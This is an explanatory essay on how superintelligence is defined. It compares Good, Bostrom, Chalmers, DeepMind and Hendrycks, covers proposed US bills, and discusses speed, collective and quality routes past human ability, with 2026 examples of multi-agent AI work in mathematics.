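# Superintelligence as a concept: definitions, prediction, comprehension and animal analogies

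## What superintelligence means and why people disagree about it

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all kinds of thinking. Most writers who use the word mean artificial superintelligence (ASI), though the idea doesn't require a computer. They define the exact threshold differently and, as of the end of 2026, disagree about whether any existing AI has reached it.

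Noah Smith, an economics writer, wrote in a 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion, that "AGI", "ASI", or whatever one wants to call it, is "certainly here". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Most authors treat it as a stage before artificial superintelligence (ASI). Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, does not think AI has reached even AGI. In September 2026 he called announcements of its arrival premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, and kept his estimate of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI", the lowest grade on his scale, by 2028. Inc. Russia reported that he raised the figure to 65% in late November.

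Well-informed people who disagree this much about the same systems mostly agree on the facts. Explaining how that is possible requires a few terms.

### The basic terms

In this debate, *intelligence* usually means something like the ability to achieve goals by using information. This rough definition deliberately leaves out consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) does so explicitly in *The Singularity*. For the purposes of his argument, he treats intelligence as a matter of what a system does and is disposed to do, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

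An *agent* is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. People, foxes, and programs that can book a holiday when asked are all agents. A *domain* is a class of problems, such as chess or medical diagnosis, in which observers can compare performances.

Chess programs are the standard example of *narrow* ability. They have been stronger than the best human players since around the turn of the century, but they can't do anything else, such as discuss the game in English or learn bridge from a rule book. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* makes the same point with a calculator, which beats people at arithmetic without being more intelligent than they are in any meaningful sense. A system with *general* ability can handle many domains, including problems that nobody prepared it for, as people can.

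Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and AI agents, fit neither description well. They work across many domains, so they are not narrow, but the same system is superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. This is an *uneven ability profile*, which many writers call "jagged" and Smith sometimes calls "spiky". He adds that the human profile also looks uneven compared with those of other species, since his rabbit tells sounds apart far better than he does.

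### How much of the dispute is about words

Smith bases his verdict on a combination of two sets of abilities. In an earlier essay, which Asia Times reprinted, he points out that computers had long surpassed people in memory and calculation but lacked language, concepts and pattern recognition. Language models added those at roughly human level. A system with both sets of abilities can read an entire scientific literature in minutes, be an expert in every complex subject at once and work on a proof without sleeping, and no human can do any of that. Smith grants that people remain better at some things. He thinks AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at deciding where to get lunch, because there may be little room for improvement. This doesn't change his verdict, because his standard requires only broad competence and some abilities far beyond those of humans.

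Legg judges an AI by the gaps in its abilities. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including feats such as developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and ASI goes beyond that.

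In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg described a test for AGI to Patel. Testers would first check that the machine matches human performance on every task in a broad range of cognitive tasks. Then they would look for a new task on which it still falls short of people. If they make a real effort and find none, the machine is an AGI for all practical purposes. A machine that can produce a brilliant proof still fails if it can't do one ordinary task that people can.

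One way to test whether a dispute is only about words is to restate it without the disputed word. Smith says some AI systems can do mental work that no human can, and nothing in Legg's position rules that out. Smith also says ordinary people still do some things better, and Legg's refusal to declare AGI implies the same. They mostly disagree about whether the label should depend on what an AI system does best or on what it still does worse than people.

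Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, had this argument in public on 22 November 2026. Musk, responding to a post about a new mathematical proof, said on X that superintelligence had unmistakably arrived. LeCun replied by pointing to a skill AI still lacks. He said no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence.

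Companies and governments also have their own reasons to prefer one label to another. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Tom's Guide reports that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" on their third-quarter earnings calls, about a month after President Trump ordered federal agencies to make the same substitution. The heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI". An investor who hears the new term learns very little about what the product can do.

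People who define AGI the same way can still disagree about when it will arrive, which is a factual question that events will settle. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both reserve the term for a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity. Yet in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) predicted that nobody would see AGI this decade, while by October Hassabis expected it within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

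### Where the idea came from

People disagree about superintelligence partly because the word has been tied to a prediction from the start. The prediction came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two used to discuss intelligent machines and an automatic chess player.

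In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby could then probably be built at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good thought an "explosive development in science" would follow, meaning far faster progress than ever before. His guess for the date was 1978.

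Three years later, Good (1965) turned the recipe into a definition and an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than any human can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

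Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. He also reports that Leslie Pendleton, Good's long-time assistant, remembered Good changing his mind about the intelligence explosion later in life.

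Good's term did not last. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's definition but wrote of superhuman intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used "superintelligence", the term now in use, for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, traces the word to 1822, when it referred to God, and finds it used to mean greater than normal intelligence from about 1876. It stayed rare in books until around 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was published, and then became much more common. News coverage rose sharply around 2022, probably because of ChatGPT.

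Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass people in all intellectual activities, including designing machines. Any machine that meets it is therefore a better designer of machines than any human, and that is what starts the explosion. A system could meet Smith's standard by reading faster than any scientist, but it might not be better than the best engineers at designing AI, so researchers would have to test that separately. In November 2026 Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reported that AI systems help developers by writing code, running experiments and analysing results, but that none had yet developed its own successor with full autonomy.

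So when Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, writes that superintelligence arrived with "No takeoff. No explosion", he hasn't refuted Good. He is using the word for something weaker than Good described. (Good's argument could still fail on its own terms. Chalmers notes that it assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that one can compare it between systems, and it also needs each machine actually to do what it is capable of doing.)

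In the 1962 essay, Good also considered a weaker outcome, in which machines would reach a limit and be "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and for work that needs a modicum of intelligence and an immense memory. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of it would seem uninspired by gifted human standards. Good didn't expect machines to stop at that limit. His description fits the chatbots of 2023 fairly well, but it no longer fits what AI does in mathematics.

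### AI in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. Inc. Russia reports that the original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning, and that by 27 November Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks, with all the main ones successful. Earlier in the year, Noahpinion notes, an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to work out the goals and workings of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. According to AGI Society, it scored 62.7% in the standard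 set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. But the International AI Safety Report 2026, summarised by Outlook India, found that general-purpose systems still make basic errors in multi-step projects and generate false information. In an April interview, Tom's Guide reports, Hassabis said continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning were still unsolved problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model, has the intelligence but is a step back in many forms of usefulness.

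### Three questions

Someone who accepts every fact in that account can still ask which tasks should count in defining superintelligence, which humans should set the standard, and how far a machine must surpass them. Good, Smith and Legg would each answer differently, and the choice of definition determines whether the first step of an argument like Good's works.

Another question is what anyone can know about a superintelligence in advance. One view, now associated with Vinge, is that nobody can predict exactly what an agent more capable than themselves will do. If that is right, it has to be consistent with the fact that anyone can predict who will win a game between a grandmaster and a chess program.

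The third question is whether animals are a guide to superintelligence. Sosin writes that people had expected machines with thoughts as far beyond his own as his are beyond his dog's, and others say that humans could no more grasp a superintelligence than a bee could grasp economics. These comparisons appeal to people because animals supply the only large gaps between minds that anyone has been able to study. Anyone who relies on them still needs to argue that the gap between a person and a machine would resemble the gap between a bee and a person.

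## The parts of a definition: which tasks, which humans, and by how much

To check a claim that a program translates better than people, a reader needs to know what kinds of text it covers, which people the program beat, by how much, and what time and resources each side had. The program may beat a professional translator who has ten minutes and no dictionary but lose to the same translator given a week.

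Every definition of superintelligence has four parts, whether or not its author states them: a range of tasks, a *comparison class* (the humans a system must beat), a margin, and the time and tools each side may use. Authors usually address the first two, but few mention time and tools, even though these matter a lot.

### Beating the best individual

A machine does not meet Good's definition if people still beat it at even one intellectual skill. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom relaxed "all" to "practically every field" but kept the best human brains as the standard. He listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, which excludes a machine that is brilliant only at technical work. In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, he wrote of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version no longer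 mentions the best brains, so it is unclear whether "humans" means ordinary people or the top expert in each domain, though the 1998 paper suggests the top expert.

"Virtually all" is hard to apply because tasks can be grouped into domains in many ways. Someone who counts mathematics as one domain and housework as fifty will get a different percentage from someone who counts fifty branches of mathematics and treats housework as one domain. A claim that a system outperforms humans in 95% of domains therefore depends heavily on how the domains were divided.

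In 1998, Bostrom declined to call companies or the scientific community superintelligences, even though they can do things that no individual can. He thought that they aren't intellects and that they do many things much worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His definition also compares machines with individual brains, so a large laboratory could still outperform a machine that is superintelligent in his sense.

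In his 2010 paper, Chalmers distinguished three grades of machine intelligence. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He separated them because his argument moves from AI to AI+ and then to AI++, and a critic can accept one step and reject the next.

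Chalmers specifies the size of the margin, while Good and Bostrom say only "far" and "greatly". This makes AI++ harder to check than AI+. Applying the first two grades, AI and AI+, only requires ranking minds, but applying AI++ requires comparing two distances between them. That comparison makes sense only if intelligence has something like units, and it is not obvious how anyone would measure how far a mouse is below Einstein.

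### A ladder of percentiles

*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares systems with humans by percentile rather than by distance. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper grades narrow and general systems separately, so a chess engine can be a superhuman narrow system without qualifying for any general level. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a general system at the superhuman level.

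A general system has to reach the required percentile on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. LeCun's complaint that no car can yet drive itself everywhere would count against a system only if that range included driving, which it probably doesn't. Morris and colleagues left open what proportion counts as "most" and whether some tasks should be compulsory.

Percentiles are easier to work with than comparisons to mice, but they measure only how many people a system beats, not by how much. A system that slightly outperforms the world's best person in each field and one that makes all human experts look like beginners are both at 100%. So the scheme can't be used to specify a margin at the level where the other authors care most about it. Morris and colleagues also left open whether the humans may use tools, including AI tools.

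### A research field with ten years

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher bar, requiring an ASI to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. It defines AGI as roughly matching a median human on most cognitive tasks, which is about the "competent" level on the earlier ladder. Like the earlier paper, it comes mostly from Google DeepMind, and Legg is an author of both. It doesn't count systems such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as ASI because each is superhuman in a single domain.

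They chose to compare AI with human groups because a single AI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it would be odd to compare all of them with one person. Using groups also avoids having to decide where one AI ends and a team of AIs begins. They define a collective's performance as the best result that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could achieve. If one person would do better alone, the AI has to beat that person's result instead.

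The definition compares an ASI with tens of thousands of expert-level people, about as many as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. These people coordinate well and work for ten years on a single problem, using the technology and accumulated culture (textbooks, education and so on) that existed in 2010. An ASI has to outperform such a group reliably and do the same work in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more". At a factor of 10, it would have to do in one year what takes 20,000 experts 200,000 person-years.

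The definition includes a date because better tools make humans more capable. A structural engineer with a laptop can do calculations that would have taken a room of Victorian engineers months, although nobody thinks engineers' brains have improved. If the humans in the comparison could always use the latest technology, the standard would rise every year. In the extreme case, no system could ever meet it, because the humans could build an ASI and have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues note that their group of experts wouldn't have the means to do this.

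The real history of that decade suggests they are right. A large and increasingly well-funded field started from the technology of 2010, and ten years later it had GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs but was nowhere near ASI. (Their imaginary group is better coordinated than the real one was, so the comparison isn't exact.)

The factor of ten seems too strict if taken literally, because some work takes a long time for reasons that have nothing to do with thinking. For example, an ASI could not speed up a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, though it could choose a better drug to test or find a way to avoid the trial. The factor of ten makes most sense for problems where progress is limited mainly by thinking. The authors probably mean it this way, since they offer it as added "flavor" for a deliberately coarse definition.

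Nobody is going to run the contest, either, because it would mean hiring a research field for a decade and taking away everything its members had learned since 2010. The nearest substitute is a problem that people had worked on for a long time before 2010 without solving, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which was 151 years old by then. Its recent proof is strong evidence about one problem. But tens of thousands of coordinated specialists never worked on that problem full time, and a system that wins in mathematics still has to win in nearly every other field.

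### When people add nothing

Genewein and colleagues considered another way to handle the changing human baseline, which they call the "human obsolescence" definition. It compares the system's performance alone with its performance when working with a large group of humans. If the two are virtually identical, the system is an ASI. This definition needs no fixed date because it tests only whether the humans improve the result, whatever tools they use.

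Chess shows why this bar can be higher. A computer beat the world champion in a match in 1997, but for some years afterwards a person working with an engine could still outplay an engine working alone. Genewein and colleagues think the gap between beating people and no longer benefiting from their help could be quite large for general intelligence, since people may be able to use AI to extend their own abilities far into the range where the AI outperforms unaided people.

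They kept the other definition anyway, partly because "obsolescence" could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add no cognitive work to what a system does, somebody would still have to use it to produce things people find useful and worthwhile. A restaurant customer contributes nothing to the cooking, but the cooks would have little reason to cook without orders.

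None of these definitions limits how much the machine may spend, which leaves a gap in the fourth part because money buys computing time. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload could fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If the definition included a budget of $1 million per problem, the same software could fail this year and pass in 2032. I don't think this makes cost part of intelligence, but anyone who wants to know how a superintelligence would affect the economy will need to consider it.

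### A battery of abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for ten abilities, including reading and writing, reasoning, working memory and speed, and each contributes up to 10% of the total score. The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

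The published scores are out of date, but they show how the method works. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that developers can hide such a gap with workarounds, such as letting a model reread an enormous amount of text instead of remembering it. They also warned against trusting the total score, since a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have something like amnesia.

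Genewein and colleagues would judge a system only by its results. If a system with no long-term memory outperformed a research field by taking very good notes, they would have no reason to mark it down, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would mark it down for the missing memory. The approach of Hendrycks and colleagues is better at finding out what a system lacks, and a developer could use it right away, which isn't possible with a comparison against 20,000 experts. But their scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't distinguish a slightly superhuman system from a vastly superhuman one. For superintelligence, they use Bostrom's wording instead.

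### Petitions and laws

In October 2025 hundreds of public figures signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. An introductory paragraph above the call defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

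"All humans" can mean each human individually, which is close to Bostrom's threshold, or all humans working together, which is higher than even Genewein's. The ambiguity hardly matters for a petition, because people who disagree about the exact threshold can still agree that they don't want companies to rush towards it.

The exact definition matters much more in a law that can send someone to prison. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a law, and their description of the systems it targeted changed within the month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the plan, covered any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that could easily be modified to have them. Under that wording, a machine only as good as people would be a superintelligence,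 though most authors would call it an AGI.

In their press release for the bill, which they introduced on 23 September, Sanders and Casar described an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*), so matching humans was no longer enough. They still didn't specify which humans. A good chatbot may already qualify if the comparison is with median adults, but it probably doesn't if the comparison is with the best experts in each domain.

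A second branch of the definition covers any AI capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, whatever its range of tasks and however it compares with humans. A system that could design an unstoppable pathogen and do nothing else would count, although Bostrom and Genewein would both call it narrow. This is a strange definition of intelligence, but legislators are trying to prevent a disaster, and a narrow system could cause one.

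A ban also has a timing problem, because developers find out how capable a system is by building and testing it, and by then they have already done what the law was supposed to prevent. Sanders and Casar's bill would therefore also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, the bill lists six such traits and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one.

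The first trait on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release credits existing models with automating research to build smarter AI, so by that account the bill would outlaw systems that companies already run. This reading seems right, and it puts the bill's practical threshold far below what its title suggests. Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants, since the sponsors do mean to halt advanced development, at least for a while.

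The bill's wording needs care because it carries criminal penalties. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, though it also says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Reason adds that criminal liability extends to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer can be reckless about a threshold only if there is some way to tell that it is near. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Genewein and colleagues can say that intelligence lies on a continuum and that they don't need an exact cut-off, because their definition carries no criminal penalties.

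An earlier bill gets round part of this difficulty by using two definitions. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics, all of which a system must have or be easy to modify to have:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
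- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify its own functions in ways that might plausibly circumvent human control.

But a company's duties under the bill depend on whether training the system took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, not on any of this. A company above that threshold would have to take part in a government testing programme, whose tasks include assessing whether AI could reach superintelligence, or pay at least $1 million a day.

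A count of operations is a crude guide to intelligence, but a company can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it afterwards. A threshold based on it also goes out of date as training algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues put that improvement at about threefold a year. At that rate, after two years a company could get the performance that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations with about a ninth as many, and the law would no longer apply to it. Hawley and Blumenthal allowed for a change of definition, but the Secretary of Energy would have to propose it and Congress would have to enact a resolution approving it, which may well be too slow to keep up with the algorithms.

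A statute can define its own terms, which is useful when people in government use the same word differently. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, from Common Dreams, reports that the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "only encourage" superintelligence, by which he meant AI in general.

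### One system under every definition

Imagine a system called Osprey and a reasonable list of 1,000 cognitive tasks. Osprey beats every living individual by a wide margin on 950 of them, roughly matches a competent professional on 40, and does worse than most adults on the last ten, which are simple. For example, it can't reliably remember a new instruction from last week or tell from a photograph which of two badly stacked shelves will fall. Osprey also does worse than a whole research field. Given a year to design a better battery, it produces a worse one than 20,000 coordinated experts would in ten years with the tools of 2010.

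| Definition | Verdict on Osprey | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Not ultraintelligent | People still win at some tasks |
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2014 | Superintelligent, if 95% is "virtually all" | Only individuals count as rivals |
| Chalmers, 2010 | AI+, probably not AI++ | It can lose to a group of humans |
| Morris and colleagues | Probably superhuman, the top level | It beats everyone on most tasks |
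| Genewein and colleagues, main definition | AGI, not ASI | The research field wins |
| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | Not ASI | People can still improve its results |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI | Its memory is below the human level |
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligent only if "all humans" means each one singly | The research field wins |
| Sanders and Casar, as introduced | Superintelligent, and illegal | It exceeds humans in most domains |
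| U.S. Senate bill of 2025 | Undecided | Nothing is known of its autonomy or self-modification |

Chalmers doesn't discuss groups, so we have to infer how his definition applies to Osprey. No number of mice, however well they cooperated, could design a better battery than a good engineer. If Osprey were as far above people as people are above mice, 20,000 people shouldn't be able to beat it either. The comparison with mice isn't conclusive, because people can divide up a problem and pool their results in ways that mice can't.

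Osprey is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but falls short of AGI by Hendrycks's, even though most people think of AGI as the earlier stage. The results differ because Bostrom allows a few exceptions and Hendrycks tests for the kind of weakness that Osprey has. Osprey would fail Legg's test for AGI for the same reason.

Suppose Osprey's developers fix the ten simple failures and change nothing else. Osprey may then pass as an AGI under Hendrycks's definition, but Genewein and colleagues would still not call it an ASI, because it still does worse than the research field. Suppose instead that the developers leave the failures unfixed and run 100,000 copies of Osprey on the battery problem. If the copies cooperate well, they might beat the field on that problem and on most others, although no single copy is any cleverer. Genewein and colleagues could then call the whole collection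 an ASI, even though it still couldn't tell which shelf was about to fall.

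## Faster, more numerous or better: three ways to exceed human thought

Developers could make a system like the imaginary Osprey more capable by running many copies of it, running one copy much faster, or redesigning it so that it has ideas that neither extra speed nor extra copies would have produced. In his 2014 book, Bostrom calls the results collective, speed and quality superintelligence, respectively. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares this with baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes.

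### Thinking faster

A mind that worked exactly like a human one but 1,000 times faster would have nearly 17 hours to think while somebody spent a minute typing their next question. To that person, it would seem to answer at once and always be thoroughly prepared. The mind itself would experience the world as very slow, since a ten-second remark would seem to last almost three hours. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might cope partly by being tiny or by living in a virtual world.

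A simple formula shows how much waiting, such as the years a drug trial takes, limits the gain from faster thinking. Let p be the fraction of the project's time that goes on thinking, and s the factor by which the thinking speeds up. The speed-up of the whole project, S, is then:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The part of a task that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole task can go, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. A ten-year project might consist of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. If thinking runs 1,000 times faster, the nine years shrink to about three days, but the experiments still take a year. The project runs only about 10 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would not raise the speedup above 10. If half the original time is spent waiting, the limit is 2.

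Small speed-ups lose much less of their effect. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. On the same ten-year project, thinking 2.5 times faster would make the whole project about 2.2 times faster.

The formula treats the year of experiments as fixed, though a fast thinker could probably shorten it. With so much time to plan, it could choose experiments that each rule out more possibilities, run several at once and replace some with calculation. If it halved the waiting, the project would run nearly 20 times faster, a bigger gain than it would get from thinking another 1,000 times faster. It would still have to wait for the remaining experiments. Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, which is probably one reason AI has had so many of its most dramatic successes in mathematics.

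AI research depends on experiments, because researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. We would expect this if experiments limited the pace of research, but it doesn't prove that they did, since the experiments may also have improved and many of the tokens may have been used for other work.

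### Adding more minds

A collective superintelligence would look like a very capable organisation. A conversation with any one member might be unimpressive, but together they would finish projects that no member could finish in a lifetime. They would do best at tasks that they could split up and work on at the same time. But *Superintelligence 5* points out that if the task is to find one fact online, a person working at ten times normal speed takes a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people are only a bit faster than one.

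Digital minds have an advantage here because people can copy them quickly, whereas training a human expert takes decades and nobody can duplicate one. In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed techniques for putting Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, on a firm mathematical footing. His work was very complicated and remained unfinished until an OpenAI model built on it to prove the result in October 2026. The physicist Edward Witten thinks that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

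Copies can also pool what they learn afterwards. Genewein and colleagues describe how this could work for identical AIs. Each copy calculates how its internal settings should change based on its experience, the group averages those changes, and every copy applies the average. Human surgeons can only write up their cases, which others may not read. Sharing has limits even for machines, because a recording of another agent's decisions doesn't always contain enough information to learn how to make them. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may be less useful than a thousand different experts.

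Coordination also gets harder as a group grows. A team of ten has 45 pairs of members who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 1,000 has 499,500. In one test, researchers gave 50 AI agents three hours to build a thriving civilisation in the video game Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for a single piece of bone meal. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear reply, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with no obvious hierarchy.

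A team of agents isn't always worth the money. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a programming test, using two models at two levels of effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, got better results from agents that shared their findings through a common folder than from agents working separately. On ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar environments, a communicating team matched four times as many separate agents, and its advantage grew with its size. Teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could. Four agents wrote a 1,957-byte program for recognising handwritten digits, while the smallest human version was 2,461 bytes. But separate agents sometimes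 did better when computing time was short or there was no clear measure of progress.

Teams of up to 33 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved no more than about 8% of the tasks on ARC-AGI-3. Sonnet 4.6 was a fairly weak model by late 2026, and the much stronger GPT-6 Astra scored over 60% even in the standard set-up. The two figures come from different evaluations and aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that using a better model can help more than adding many copies of a weaker one. Naam similarly argues that more agents mainly help a system solve many problems quickly and add much less to its ability to solve harder ones, though he grants that the data are limited.

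### Two very long proofs

The clearest recent examples of exceeding human thought through speed and numbers come from checking mathematics. A published proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. To *formalise* it is to write out every step in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise it in 2024, and mathematicians expected the work to take years. Dozens of Claude agents completed Anthropic's formalisation in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved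 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which others, so any agent can look up what to attempt next.

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a repeat in which 1,000 agents worked without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They needed 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time. The speedup was not due only to the extra agents, because they also ran a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results that the earlier team had already proved.

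One piece of the proof, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, delayed the rest. An agent had earlier estimated the chance of finishing it at under 1%. According to iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the lead agent eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks. They finished 28.4 hours into the project, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later. Amdahl's law applies to extra workers as well as to faster ones. However many agents join, a project takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps.

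In October the start-up Axiom Math formalised a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. It proves that mathematicians have a complete list of these groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

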